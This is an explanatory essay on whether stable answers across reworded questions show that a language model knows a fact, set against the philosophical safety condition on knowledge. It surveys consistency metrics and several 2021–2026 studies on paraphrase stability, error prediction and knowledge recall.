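# Do stable answers show that a language model knows? Answer-stability scores and the safety condition on knowledge

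## The safety condition and the stability scores

The safety condition is the proposal that a person knows something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it. It comes from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and reasons for belief. Its best-known defenders are Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard, who developed it starting in the late 1990s.

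Answer-stability scores come from the testing of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A researcher asks a model the same question in many wordings and counts how often the answers stay the same, or stay correct. If the model names the right city in response to one wording and the wrong city in response to another, the score drops.

Someone who asks whether a belief is safe and someone who tests whether an answer is stable both want to know what would have happened if things had gone slightly differently, which a single correct answer can't show. A high stability score might therefore seem to measure safety, and so to show that the model knows the answer. On one view, stable correct answers are indeed knowledge. On another, a model can know something and still answer unstably. On a third, rewording a question does not test safety. Judging between these views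 requires an exact statement of the safety condition and an exact account of what the scores count.

### A true belief that is right by luck

On a natural account of knowledge, a person knows something if they believe it, it is true, and they have good reasons for believing it. In 1948, Bertrand Russell described a case that meets all three conditions but still falls short of knowledge. In the version given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, a woman looks at a clock that reads noon and believes that it is noon. Her belief is true, and she has good reasons for it, since people ordinarily tell the time by looking at a clock. But this clock stopped working exactly twelve hours earlier. If she had looked five minutes sooner, she would have formed the same belief, and it would have been false.

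Most epistemologists conclude that she does not know what time it is. Such examples are called Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who made the point famous in 1963 with cases of his own. *In defence of modest anti-luck epistemology* (Pritchard 2012) uses one in which Roddy looks into a field, in good light and at close range, and sees what he takes to be a sheep. He is actually looking at a hairy dog, but a real sheep happens to be hidden behind it, so his belief that there is a sheep in the field is true.

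Some philosophers replied that the reasons in such cases were not good enough and tried to require better ones. Roddy's case makes this look unpromising, because his reasons are about as good as eyesight ever provides, and a requirement strict enough to exclude them would also exclude much ordinary knowledge. The problem seems to be the connection between the belief and the fact, because the animal that makes Roddy's belief true played no part in his forming it. Other philosophers therefore looked for a condition that rules out luck directly, and most of them dropped the requirement for reasons.

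Some kinds of luck don't prevent knowledge, though. In another of Pritchard's examples, Peter happens to walk past just as two senior colleagues are discussing a 5 per cent budget cut. He was lucky to be there, but he heard them clearly and now knows about the cut. Epistemic luck, the kind that does prevent knowledge, is present when a belief happens to be true but could easily have been false. Unlike the woman at the clock, Peter was not lucky in this way.

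### Three statements of safety

*Knowledge, Safety, and Questions* quotes Sosa's 1999 definition, on which a belief is safe exactly when the person would not hold it unless it were true. The woman at the clock does not have a safe belief, because at five to twelve she would still believe that it is noon.

Williamson's version, from his book *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), is that if one knows, "one could not easily have been wrong in a similar case". He does not offer this as part of a set of conditions that add up to knowledge, because he thinks the search for such a set is futile. 3:16 AM's *John Hawthorne Maps Out Williamsonian Safety Conditions in Epistemology*, an account of an analysis by the philosopher John Hawthorne, compares the danger of error Williamson has in mind to the danger of falling off a cliff. A walker at the edge is in danger of falling even if she does not fall,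 and a believer can likewise be in danger of error even if the belief is true.

Pritchard starts with luck. He defines a lucky event as one that happens but fails to happen in a wide range of similar situations that begin in the same way. A lottery win is an example. A belief is safe, then, if it is true and could not easily have been false while resting on the same basis. Pritchard adds that luck comes in degrees. If a sniper's bullet misses one man by inches and another by many feet, the first man's escape is luckier, because less would have had to change for the bullet to hit him. Pritchard treats error in the same graded way, allowing no false belief in the situations nearest to the actual one and tolerating more of it the further out a situation lies. Sosa and Williamson, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads them, tolerate none in any situation that counts as close.

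A close case is a possible situation similar enough to the actual one that an error in it counts against safety. The two situations can have different histories. Suppose a shopper sees red shoes under red lamps, but the owner could easily have put out white shoes, which would have looked just as red. The shopper does not know that the shoes are red, even though the two situations diverged hours before she came in. A close case can also fall slightly earlier or later than the actual one. In the broken clock example, one falls at five to twelve.

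Nobody can say precisely how similar is similar enough, and Williamson does not think anyone can without relying on the notion of knowledge itself. In many cases, he thinks, one may have to decide whether the person knows before deciding whether the belief was safe. Critics find this circular. According to 3:16 AM, Hawthorne considers avoiding the circularity by defining closeness in terms of physical chance, but finds that this counts too many beliefs about the past as safe and too few about the future. The past is fixed, so its chance is one, and any dogmatic belief about it that happens to be true would count as safe. Hardly any belief about tomorrow would, because there is always some minute chance of catastrophe.

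Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, likewise holds that safety has the structure of possibility and closeness rather than probability. This is one difference between safety and a stability score, which is a proportion. If nine wordings in ten get the right answer, the score of 0.9 shows what share of the wordings fail, but not how close the failing one is to the question actually asked.

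The basis of a belief is the method or process by which the person forms it. Safety theorists hold the basis fixed when they compare cases, because the condition would otherwise be far too strict. Suppose a woman sees that a man is sitting down, but a liar could easily have told her he was sitting when he was not. She still knows that he is sitting, because she would have formed the false belief by trusting the liar, not by looking.

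Whether a belief is safe also depends on how finely we divide one basis from another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who sees a pencil on a desk and walks slowly backwards until it is a blur. If "looking at the pencil" is a single basis throughout, the mistakes she would make from across the room count against what she believes from a foot away, and even up close she does not know that there is a pencil in front of her. Williamson avoids this by dividing bases very finely, so that even seeing a dachshund and seeing a wolf count as different ones. Finer divisions make it easier for a belief to count as safe, because fewer possible errors share its basis. Nobody has settled how finely to divide bases for people, and it is no clearer for a language model, where the basis might be anything from the whole program to the processing of one exact string of words.

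Safety theorists also disagree over whether one false belief in a close case is enough to defeat knowledge (strong safety) or whether a few are tolerable (weak safety). They disagree, too, over whether only errors about the same proposition count (proposition safety) or whether any false answer to the same question does (answer safety). They agree that safety is at most necessary for knowledge, not sufficient. *Knowledge, Safety, and Questions* describes a prisoner in a maximum-security jail who believes that a coin is an oracle. He tosses it, and the result convinces him that he will still be in prison tomorrow night. His belief could not easily be false, since he is so unlikely to be anywhere else, but it is not knowledge.

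Safety requires that the belief would still have been true in the close cases where the person holds it. Sensitivity, a rival condition that Robert Nozick proposed in 1981, requires instead that the person would not have held the belief if it had been false.

### How a stability test runs

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a test of this kind in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They took questions from four public collections, two factual and two mathematical, and had GPT-4.1-mini write several paraphrases of each question. They instructed the model to vary the structure in some paraphrases, for example by reordering clauses, and the tone in others, for example by making the question formal or casual.

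A paraphrase that alters the question would spoil the test, because a different answer might then be correct. The researchers filtered the candidates in stages. They dropped any paraphrase that shared 80 percent or more of its words with the original, as too similar to be worth asking. They then used GPT-4.1-mini to check whether the two questions asked for exactly the same information, and a second program to check that each implied the other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 of the pairs and agreed with the automatic verdict on 92 to 98 percent of them, depending on the collection. Even at that rate, a few faulty paraphrases could remain, and one in a set of ten wordings can be enough to produce an odd answer.

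The researchers gave every wording to thirteen models with random sampling switched off, so that differences between replies come from the wording and not from chance. For the factual questions, four language models graded each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A label counted only if at least three graders, including the two stronger ones, agreed on it. "Not attempted" covers abstentions, such as "I don't know".

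The scores are simple functions of these labels. A test has N questions. For each question, n is the number of wordings and c is the number of correct replies.

- All-wordings accuracy = (number of questions with c = n) ÷ N
- Majority accuracy = (number of questions whose most frequent label is "correct") ÷ N
- Average accuracy = (sum of c/n over all questions) ÷ N
- Any-wording accuracy = (number of questions with c ≥ 1) ÷ N

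All-wordings accuracy is never higher than average accuracy, which is never higher than any-wording accuracy. The name "majority" is slightly misleading, because with three labels the most frequent one may cover fewer than half the replies. For example, four correct replies, three false ones and three abstentions give a majority score of "correct".

Two further scores measure agreement regardless of which label is correct. For each question, p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of replies that carry each label.

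- Mode share = the largest of p₁, p₂, …
- Pairwise disagreement = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

The second formula gives the chance that two wordings, drawn independently at random, receive different labels. The chance that both are labelled "correct" is the square of the share of correct replies, and the same holds for each of the other labels. Adding these squares gives the chance of agreement, and subtracting the sum from 1 gives the chance of disagreement. With eight correct replies and two false ones, the chance of disagreement is 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32.

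These measures can differ widely on real data. On SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 answered 38.3 percent correctly in the original wording and 37.4 percent on average across the wordings. Average accuracy barely changed, but on about 30 percent of the questions the replies received at least two different labels. Some questions went from right to wrong under rewording and others from wrong to right, so the losses and gains nearly cancelled in the average.

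### Six response patterns

Suppose a researcher asks a language model which city is the capital of Australia, wording the question ten different ways. The correct answer is Canberra, and the tempting wrong one is Sydney. Here are six invented patterns of reply.

1. All ten replies are "Canberra".
2. Eight replies are "Canberra" and two are "I don't know".
3. Eight replies are "Canberra" and two are "Sydney".
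4. All ten replies are "Sydney".
5. All ten replies are correct but the words vary: "Canberra", "the city of Canberra", "Canberra, not Sydney", and so on.
6. One reply is "Canberra" and nine are "Sydney".

Scored as a test with a single question, they come out as follows.

| Pattern | All-wordings accuracy | Majority accuracy | Average accuracy | Any-wording accuracy | Mode share | Pairwise disagreement |
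|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ten correct | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2. Eight correct, two abstentions | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 3. Eight correct, two false | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 4. Same false answer ten times | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5. Ten correct, in different words | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 6. One correct, nine false | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

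A model that always answers "Canberra" and a model that always answers "Sydney" get the same agreement scores, a mode share of 1 and a disagreement of 0. A model that answers "Sydney" nine times out of ten has a disagreement of 0.18, so it looks steadier than a model that is right eight times out of ten, which has a disagreement of 0.32. Agreement alone therefore doesn't show whether a model knows the answer or is in error. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) built an early consistency benchmark from fill-in-the-blank sentences. A baseline that always gave the most common answer for each type of fact was 100 percent consistent and 23.1 percent accurate.

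A model can also be stable because it hardly ever answers. In tests by Faghih and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, got more than one label on only 4.2 percent of the SimpleQA questions, against about 30 percent for GPT-4.1. But it got only 0.9 percent of the questions right in their original wording, and on a subset of SimpleQA it declined to answer 95.3 percent of the time. Ranking the two models by agreement would put Llama far ahead, even though it got almost no questions right.

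The accuracy scores fix this, since they give the model that always answers "Sydney" a zero in every column. But eight correct replies with two abstentions still get the same scores in every column as eight correct replies with two false ones. The difference could matter a good deal for safety, because the condition concerns false beliefs, and "I don't know" asserts nothing false. A single score hides this difference, but the labels preserve it, and for the factual questions Faghih and colleagues report the incorrect and unattempted shares separately.

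The disagreement score also depends on how the replies are labeled. The ten differently worded correct replies get a disagreement of 0 because the graders judged what each reply meant. A program that compared them letter by letter would treat them as ten different answers and compute a disagreement of 0.9. Coarse labels can instead hide real differences. Ten replies naming ten different wrong cities would all be labeled "incorrect" and score as perfectly stable. For this reason Faghih and colleagues compute the agreement scores for mathematical questions in two ways, once with all wrong answers lumped together and once with each wrong number as its own label, which shows the variation among wrong answers.

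### Replies in place of beliefs

The safety condition applies to beliefs, but a stability test records only replies. Comparing them requires the working assumption that a model's assertion stands in for a belief, and that a model that abstains has no belief on that question. Some object that language models have no beliefs, so the safety condition can't apply to them. Others accept that models have something like beliefs but deny that each reply expresses one.

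The milder objection has some support in how researchers interpret their own scores. Faghih and colleagues treat any-wording accuracy as an approximate upper bound on what a model has stored. They argue that when there are thousands of possible answers, a correct one is very unlikely to be a lucky guess, so one correct reply is strong evidence that the model holds the information. On this view, the model that answers "Canberra" once and "Sydney" nine times failed to retrieve the answer nine times, whereas the working assumption treats the wrong replies as nine false beliefs.

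The argument from guessing is weaker than it looks, at least for a question like this one. If a model had narrowed the answer to Canberra and four other well-known Australian cities, and picked one at random for each of ten wordings, it would answer "Canberra" at least once about 89 percent of the time. The general point that what a model has stored can differ from what it asserts still holds.

A second result from the same researchers is harder to reconcile with the assumption. They asked models to write several paraphrases of a question before answering it, and to say so if they did not know the answer. For GPT-3.5-turbo, correct answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 percent, false answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 percent, and abstentions fell from 51.3 to 19.4 percent. If every assertion indicates a belief, then writing a few paraphrases gave the model many new false beliefs. It seems more likely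 that the exercise made the model more prone to answer without much changing what it had stored. GPT-4o abstained more often after paraphrasing, so the effect varies between models.

A defender of the assumption can reply that people also bluff or keep quiet, so their assertions are imperfect evidence of what they believe, but assertion is still the usual evidence. That seems a fair reason to proceed with the assumption, provided that nobody takes a shift between "Sydney" and "I don't know" as proof that a belief has been gained or lost.

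## The view that stable correct answers are knowledge

If we treat a model's assertions as its beliefs, the simplest way to connect stability with knowledge is to say that a model knows an answer when the answer is true and stays the same however the question is worded.

Teachers already reason this way. A pupil who has memorised "Hastings, 1066" as a jingle may be able to say when the Battle of Hastings was but not in what year the Normans defeated King Harold. A pupil who can answer both questions seems to have learned the fact and not just a string of words. Someone who is guessing should also get an answer wrong eventually if asked enough questions. This standard is no stricter than the one we apply to people. Most people who know the capital of Australia can't say where they learned it, but we still say they know it.

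Jacomy and Borra (2024), who study digital media and technology, state the view most clearly in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*. They hold that perfect consistency is enough to rule out epistemic luck, and they base this on an experiment with birth dates.

### Thirty-two ways to ask for a birth date

Jacomy and Borra chose 128 people from Wikipedia's lists for France, Japan, Ethiopia and Portland, Oregon, with equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of fame. Their basic wording was an unfinished sentence for the model to complete: "Using the YYYY-MM-DD format, the precise date {name} was born is". They then made five small edits to it:

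- "exact" in place of "precise"
- "day" in place of "date"
- "birth date of" in place of "was born", with the word order adjusted
- the instruction about the format moved towards the end
- a small letter at the start of the sentence

Each edit can be present or absent, which gives 2⁵ = 32 wordings. The researchers tested all of them on seven models, running one model with two styles of prompt and another on two dates, for a total of nine set-ups and 36,864 requests. They turned random sampling off, or as close to off as the software allowed.

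They extracted the date from each reply and scored consistency with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is. The index equals 1 minus the pairwise disagreement defined earlier, with each date as its own label. If 30 of the 32 replies give one date and two give another, consistency is 0.88. If all 32 give the same date, consistency is 1, whether or not the date is right.

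GPT-4, which the researchers queried in July 2023, was the most consistent model, averaging 70.5 percent consistency. It gave the correct date 54.4 percent of the time overall, and 90.8 percent when its consistency was perfect. Falcon-7B, a small open model, gave perfectly consistent answers for 20 people and was right about one of them.

Consistency also rose with fame. Jacomy and Borra measured fame by five years of page views on the English Wikipedia, on a logarithmic scale, and found a correlation of 0.72 with consistency averaged over all the models. They attribute this to famous people's birth dates appearing more often in the training data, which makes a model recall them better. This supports the view because it suggests that stable answers come from repeated exposure to the fact, which is also how people come to know birth dates. Falcon-7B was an exception and was, if anything, less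 consistent about famous people.

Perfect scores are easier to get than they look because the researchers dropped every reply that contained no date. "I don't know" therefore never lowers a score, and a perfect score can rest on far fewer than 32 dates. FLAN-T5, another small model, gave a usable date in only about 1 percent of its replies, but it still scored perfectly on four people while being wrong about all of them.

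These models date from 2023 or earlier. In newer tests with multiple-choice questions, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models on average gave the same answer across six wordings for about 70 to 85 percent of questions. This figure can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 70.5 percent, because it counts perfectly stable questions rather than measuring the average level of agreement, and because agreement is easier with four options than when the answer could be any date in the calendar.

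### From perfect consistency to knowledge

Jacomy and Borra build on the traditional account of knowledge as justified true belief. Step by step, their argument runs as follows.

1. A subject knows something only if it is true, the subject believes it, the subject is justified in believing it, and it is not merely by epistemic luck that the belief is true.
2. Whatever a model asserts as true in its output counts as its belief.
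3. If a model answers inconsistently, its correct answers are a matter of luck, and it is not justified in giving them.
4. If a model answers with perfect consistency, this reasonably rules out luck and justifies the answer.
5. GPT-4 gave 24 February 1955 as Steve Jobs's birth date in response to all 32 wordings, and that date is correct.
6. Therefore GPT-4 knows when Steve Jobs was born.

The second step is an explicit stipulation. The researchers don't want to wait for a consensus on whether machines have beliefs, and they don't claim that a model experiences anything. The third step makes consistency necessary for knowledge. The fourth, on which the argument mostly depends, makes consistency sufficient if the answer is true and the model asserts it.

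Their reason for the fourth step draws on the disagreement between internalists and externalists in epistemology. Internalists think that whether a belief is justified depends only on the believer's state. Externalists think other facts can matter too, such as how reliable the believer's method is. Jacomy and Borra first consider whether a model's training and prompt could provide an internal justification for its answers. But training compresses the original texts and loses some of their content, so nobody can tell from internal facts alone which answers are justified. They therefore propose an external justification, which is consistency as measured in their experiment.

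The argument then uses consistency both to justify the answer and to rule out luck. Justification does not normally rule out luck, since the woman at the broken clock has good reasons for her belief and is still right only by luck. To do both, consistency must not only make an answer reasonable to trust but also show that it could not easily have been wrong, which is close to what safety requires.

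### What a claim about safety would need

Jacomy and Borra don't claim that consistent answers are safe. They mention safety once, listing it with sensitivity and reliability as proposals for dealing with luck, and say that they will not describe any of the three. Getting from their conclusion to one about safety requires several further assumptions.

One assumption behind this view is that other wordings of the question are close cases. This is easy to accept, because somebody who typed "precise" could easily have typed "exact", and if that had produced a wrong date, the right one would look lucky.

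The view also requires the model to answer every wording of a question on the same basis. If the basis of an answer is the processing of one exact string of words, then each rewording has a new basis, and whether the model gets it right has no bearing on the original answer. A defender of the view needs a broader basis, such as the model's general way of recalling birth dates.

The relevant kind of safety must also be answer safety. Jobs's birth date is presumably the same in all the close cases produced by rewording the question, so the proposition that he was born on 24 February 1955 is true in all of them. Even a model that gives the right date once and 31 wrong ones therefore satisfies proposition safety, and the wrong dates count against it only under answer safety.

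The assumption that is hardest to defend is that the model's answers to the tested wordings indicate how it would answer in the untested close cases. The safety condition covers every case in which the model could easily have answered wrongly, including many that don't involve a change of wording.

A safe answer need not be knowledge, as the example of the prisoner who trusts a coin toss shows. Most accounts would also require justification, but this view already treats consistency as justification. The defender could add that the answer must come from what the model learned from texts that record the date. The correlation with fame is some indirect evidence that answers do come from such texts, at least for the larger models.

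### How much luck small edits can exclude

The 32 answers about Steve Jobs show that varying five features of the sentence did not change GPT-4's answer. Whether they rule out luck depends on what else could have changed it. All 32 wordings are unfinished English sentences with the same formatting instruction. The test doesn't include the question of who was born on 24 February 1955, or a prompt that follows a conversation in which somebody mentioned a different date. As a test of whether the model has learned the fact or only a phrase, it is much easier than the teacher's second question about Hastings.

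The 32 correct replies are also weaker evidence than they may appear. Even if the wordings were a random sample of all the ways people might ask, 32 correct replies in a row would be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with an error rate of up to about 9 percent. Because the wordings are combinations of five edits, the replies don't establish even that limit. They therefore fall far short of showing strong safety, under which a single close error defeats knowledge.

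Falcon-7B's results show that stable answers across such similar wordings can be weak evidence of knowledge. Falcon gave the same date every time for 20 of 128 people, but 19 of those dates were wrong. It nearly always produced a date, so dropped replies don't explain these scores. If it had tossed a coin between two dates for each wording, the chance of getting the same date 32 times would have been about one in two billion. But with random sampling off, a model can guess once and repeat that guess for every sufficiently similar wording. The argument that a guesser will eventually give a different answer assumes a fresh guess each time.

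Switching off random sampling hides another source of error. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Google's Gemma 3 27B had to name the actor who voiced Gomez in a cartoon based on *The Addams Family*. Without random sampling, it always gave the right answer, John Astin. With sampling on, it sometimes said Ted Cassidy. People normally use chatbots with sampling on, so for them the wrong name is a close case, and a stability test like the one with birth dates would have missed it. Jacomy and Borra saw such variation themselves when they asked ChatGPT the same question about the singer Jon Micah Sumrall in five separate chats and received different dates.

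They partly anticipate this criticism. They say that their verdicts are relative to their procedure, and that they would welcome a more selective one, which would yield fewer cases in which a model knows. So the view can survive if a harder test replaces the 32 wordings, although some critics think that no amount of rewording would be enough.

Falcon's results raise a different problem, which more wordings might not solve. Falcon gave perfectly consistent answers about 20 people, but was right about only one of them. That answer was true, the model asserted it, and it never changed, so by the stated criterion Falcon knew that person's birth date. This is hard to believe when all its other stable answers were wrong. The natural fix is to count stability in favour of an answer only when the model's stable answers are usually true. GPT-4 would pass, since 90.8 percent of its stable answers were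 correct, and Falcon would fail. But then the value of stability depends on how well it predicts correctness, which several research groups have since measured with more varied wordings.

### Whether agreement predicts correctness

The usual measure in this work is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the model's replies disagree more on a randomly chosen question it got wrong than on a randomly chosen question it got right, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means that disagreement separates errors from correct answers perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

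Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, asked whether rewording a question reveals more than repeating it. They fixed the number of replies per question and either drew them all from one wording or spread them over several paraphrases. The paraphrases can change a question's structure as well as its words. For example, "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" becomes "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions and kept random sampling on. With twelve replies per question, the AUROC values were as follows.

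| Model and questions | One wording, twelve replies | Six wordings, two replies each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 0.692 | 0.720 |
| Llama 2 Chat, TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Llama 2 Chat, Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.731 |
| Llama 2 Base, TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama 2 Base, Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 |

With only six replies, the gain for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA was larger, from 0.790 to 0.849, so six paraphrases did about as well as twelve repetitions of one wording. Agreement across wordings therefore provides information that repetition does not, as we would expect on this view. The exception is Llama 2 Base, which gained almost nothing from rewording. It had not had the additional training that turns a language model into a chatbot, and Cox and colleagues suggest that this training makes models more sensitive to exact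 wording. All three models are now old.

In a test with newer models, Taparia and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of each question and took one reply to each, with sampling off. On TriviaQA, disagreement predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.705 for Llama 3 8B and 0.761 for Gemma 3 27B. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the AUROC was 0.518 for Llama, close to the chance level of 0.5, and 0.334 for Gemma, which means that Gemma tended to disagree with itself less on the problems it got wrong. They think that models make these errors by confidently following mistaken reasoning. Their marking may also have contributed, because they counted a reply as correct if it overlapped enough with the reference answer, and a worked solution can share most of its words with the right one and still end in the wrong number.

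A related method keeps the question unchanged but puts a neutral sentence before it. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) compared the replies of 16 models with and without such sentences. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they inserted a remark that artists might release an EP in any year of their career. Replies that shifted less were more often correct, with an average AUROC of 0.917 on simple arithmetic problems, 0.823 on SimpleQA and 0.597 on high-school statistics. The arithmetic result suggests that stability is informative in at least some areas of mathematics. In statistics, Wu and colleagues found a cluster of questions that the models answered stably but incorrectly.

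Such errors limit what agreement can show. Taparia and colleagues divided the TriviaQA questions by how much the replies varied across wordings and across repeated samples. The failure rate was 83 percent where both kinds of variation were high, and still 17 percent where both were low. Larger models may not remove the problem, since *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that errors a model repeats across samples stay as frequent or become more frequent as models grow.

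For factual questions, then, a stable answer is clearly more likely to be true than an unstable one, and paraphrasing the question in various ways is a better test than repeating it. This gives the view useful but limited support. Stability helps a user judge how far to trust an answer before checking it, but the view is about whether the model knows an answer that is already known to be true.

### Evidence of knowledge or part of it

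Jacomy and Borra make stability a part of knowledge. In their translation of the traditional account, a model's knowing something means producing a true and self-consistent output that it asserts as true. Stable answers could instead be only evidence that a model knows something, as a fever is evidence of an infection but not part of what an infection is.

Even a perfect AUROC could not establish that stability is a constituent of knowledge. Frequent exposure to a fact in training may make a model's answers about it both correct and stable. Stability would then predict correctness even if it were only a symptom of having learned the fact. The correlation with fame fits this explanation as well as it fits the constituent view.

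The difference affects how to read a mixed result. Faghih and colleagues take one correct reply as strong evidence that a model has the information. Because they use the reply only as evidence, they can add that it does not imply robustness or reliability. On their view, a model that answers "Canberra" eight times and "Sydney" twice very probably has the information. For Jacomy and Borra, the two wrong replies mean that the eight right ones were lucky.

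If the score itself is part of what knowledge is, then what a model knows depends on which wordings the researchers chose, which is strange. Suppose GPT-4 gives the right date in all 32 wordings but would give a wrong one in a thirty-third that nobody has tried. By the score, it knows the date until someone tries the extra wording, and then it doesn't, although the model hasn't changed.

The safety condition avoids this. Safety depends on how the model would answer in all the close cases, whether or not anyone tests them. If safety is necessary for knowledge, then knowledge depends partly on these possible answers, and a stability score is evidence about them. The evidence is fairly good when the wordings differ widely and most of the model's other stable answers are true, but poor when the wordings are nearly identical or the model is like Falcon.

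On this reading, if the thirty-third wording counts as a close case, the model's answer was never safe under strong safety, and the perfect score was misleading evidence. Someone who rejects the safety condition can treat the model's failure on that wording as a reason for doubt, but other evidence that the model has learned the date might outweigh it.

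## The view that knowledge survives unstable answers

A student who can't recall a date in an exam but remembers it on the bus home seems to have known it all along. Similarly, some people think a language model can know a fact and still get it wrong when the question is worded in certain ways.

Two separate arguments support this view. Researchers who test models argue that many wrong answers occur because the model fails to retrieve something it has stored. Some philosophers argue that knowledge does not require safety, so a belief can be knowledge even if it could easily have been false.

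### Questions that a model gets right only when reworded

Faghih and colleagues base the retrieval argument on questions that a model misses in the original wording but gets right in a paraphrase. They tested 1,129 questions from SimpleQA, 511 from TruthfulQA (which asks about popular misconceptions), 989 from GSM8K, and 152 from MATH-500 (harder mathematics problems). The table shows, for five of the thirteen models, the share of missed questions that the model answered correctly in at least one paraphrase.

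| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20.4% | 44.8% | 48.3% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 16.3% | 39.5% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.5% | 40.0% | 74.4% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 33.0% | 64.2% | 22.4% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 5.0% | 36.3% | 46.4% | 27.3% |

A miss can be a false answer or an abstention, so some of these rescues are changes from "I don't know" to the right answer. Some of the shares are also based on very few questions. GPT-4.1 missed only about eight of the MATH-500 problems, so its 37.5 percent represents three problems.

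Faghih and colleagues suggest that a model can miss a question when it has stored the answer because two wordings can activate different patterns inside it and so lead it to different answers. They don't test this explanation, but it fits the finding that rewording often helped the models. If the models had merely memorised the published test questions, rewording should mostly have hurt them.

The argument needs a different form for mathematics, because nobody supposes that a model has stored the answer to every problem. A correct reply to a mathematics problem shows that the model can solve it, and someone who can do a sum may still get it wrong occasionally. Only the two factual collections bear on whether a model knows a fact.

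### How often a guess would look like knowledge

The retrieval argument depends on correct answers rarely being lucky guesses, which may not hold when a model is choosing among only a few answers, as with the five Australian cities. The problem gets worse as researchers add wordings. If a model has narrowed the date of a treaty to five years and picks one at random for each wording, the chance that at least one of n wordings gets the right year is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 20 percent for one wording, 67 percent for five and 99 percent for twenty. If any-wording accuracy is the measure, then on a long enough test the model would count as knowing nearly every date it can narrow down.

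Counting the correct replies helps a little. A model that guesses at random among five years, with a new guess for each of ten wordings, should be right about twice, so one or two correct replies are no sign that it has stored the date. It would get eight or more right in fewer than one in ten thousand tests. But with sampling off, a model may give the same year every time, as Falcon-7B seems to have done with birth dates. It then has a 20 percent chance of being right in all ten wordings by luck.

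The SimpleQA results suggest that such narrowing is not typical. GPT-4.1-mini abstained on only 4.4 percent of the questions in their original wording and answered 79.9 percent incorrectly. If it had typically narrowed the answer to five candidates and guessed among them afresh each time, at least one of eight paraphrases would have produced a correct answer for about 83 percent of the questions it missed. The observed figure was 8.8 percent. So Faghih and colleagues are right that on most SimpleQA questions a guess almost never succeeds.

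But this doesn't show that the model retrieved the answers to the rescued questions. If GPT-4.1-mini had narrowed the answer to five candidates on only about one in ten of the questions it missed, guessing alone would account for all the rescues. Guesses will tend to succeed on questions where they had a fair chance. On TruthfulQA that chance is often high, because many of the questions are about whether a popular belief is true, and a model that alternates between a myth and its denial will probably give the true answer under some wording. The larger shares in that column are therefore weaker evidence of stored knowledge than the smaller ones for SimpleQA.

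### Facts that models recall only with help

Better evidence for failed retrieval comes from a test that requires more than one correct reply. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate facts a model never stored from facts it stored but can't retrieve. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

One of their examples is the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They tested whether a model had stored such a fact by giving it the source passage up to the point where the answer appears, then having it either continue the text or answer a question about the missing piece. They tested whether it could recall the fact without the passage by asking four questions. The answer to two of them was the item that comes later in the passage, and the answer to the other two, the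 reverse questions, was the item that comes first. Each pair was one question phrased two ways.

The researchers sampled eight replies to every question. They count a fact as encoded (stored) if more than half of the gradable replies are correct in at least one of the two tasks that include the passage. They count it as known if more than half are correct on each of the four questions without the passage. A model guessing at random among five candidates each time would get five or more of eight replies right only about 1 percent of the time, so this test guards against luck much better than a single correct reply does. However, a model that happens to favour the right candidate could still pass.

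The strongest models had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. When they had to answer at once, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. When they could reason at length before answering ("thinking"), they still failed to recall 11 to 12 percent. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5 percent from the most-visited. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 63.3 percent from the least-visited pages and 84.6 percent from the most-visited.

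Two further results suggest that the missing facts were in the models. Nearly all the models did worse on the reverse questions than on the direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could choose it from a list. In models built to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with 5 to 20 percent of the facts they had not encoded. If thinking merely improved a model's guesses, the difference should have been smaller. Part of the difference could still come from inference, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts from which it could work out the answer. But Calderon and colleagues chose facts that need no chain of reasoning, which makes recall the simpler explanation.

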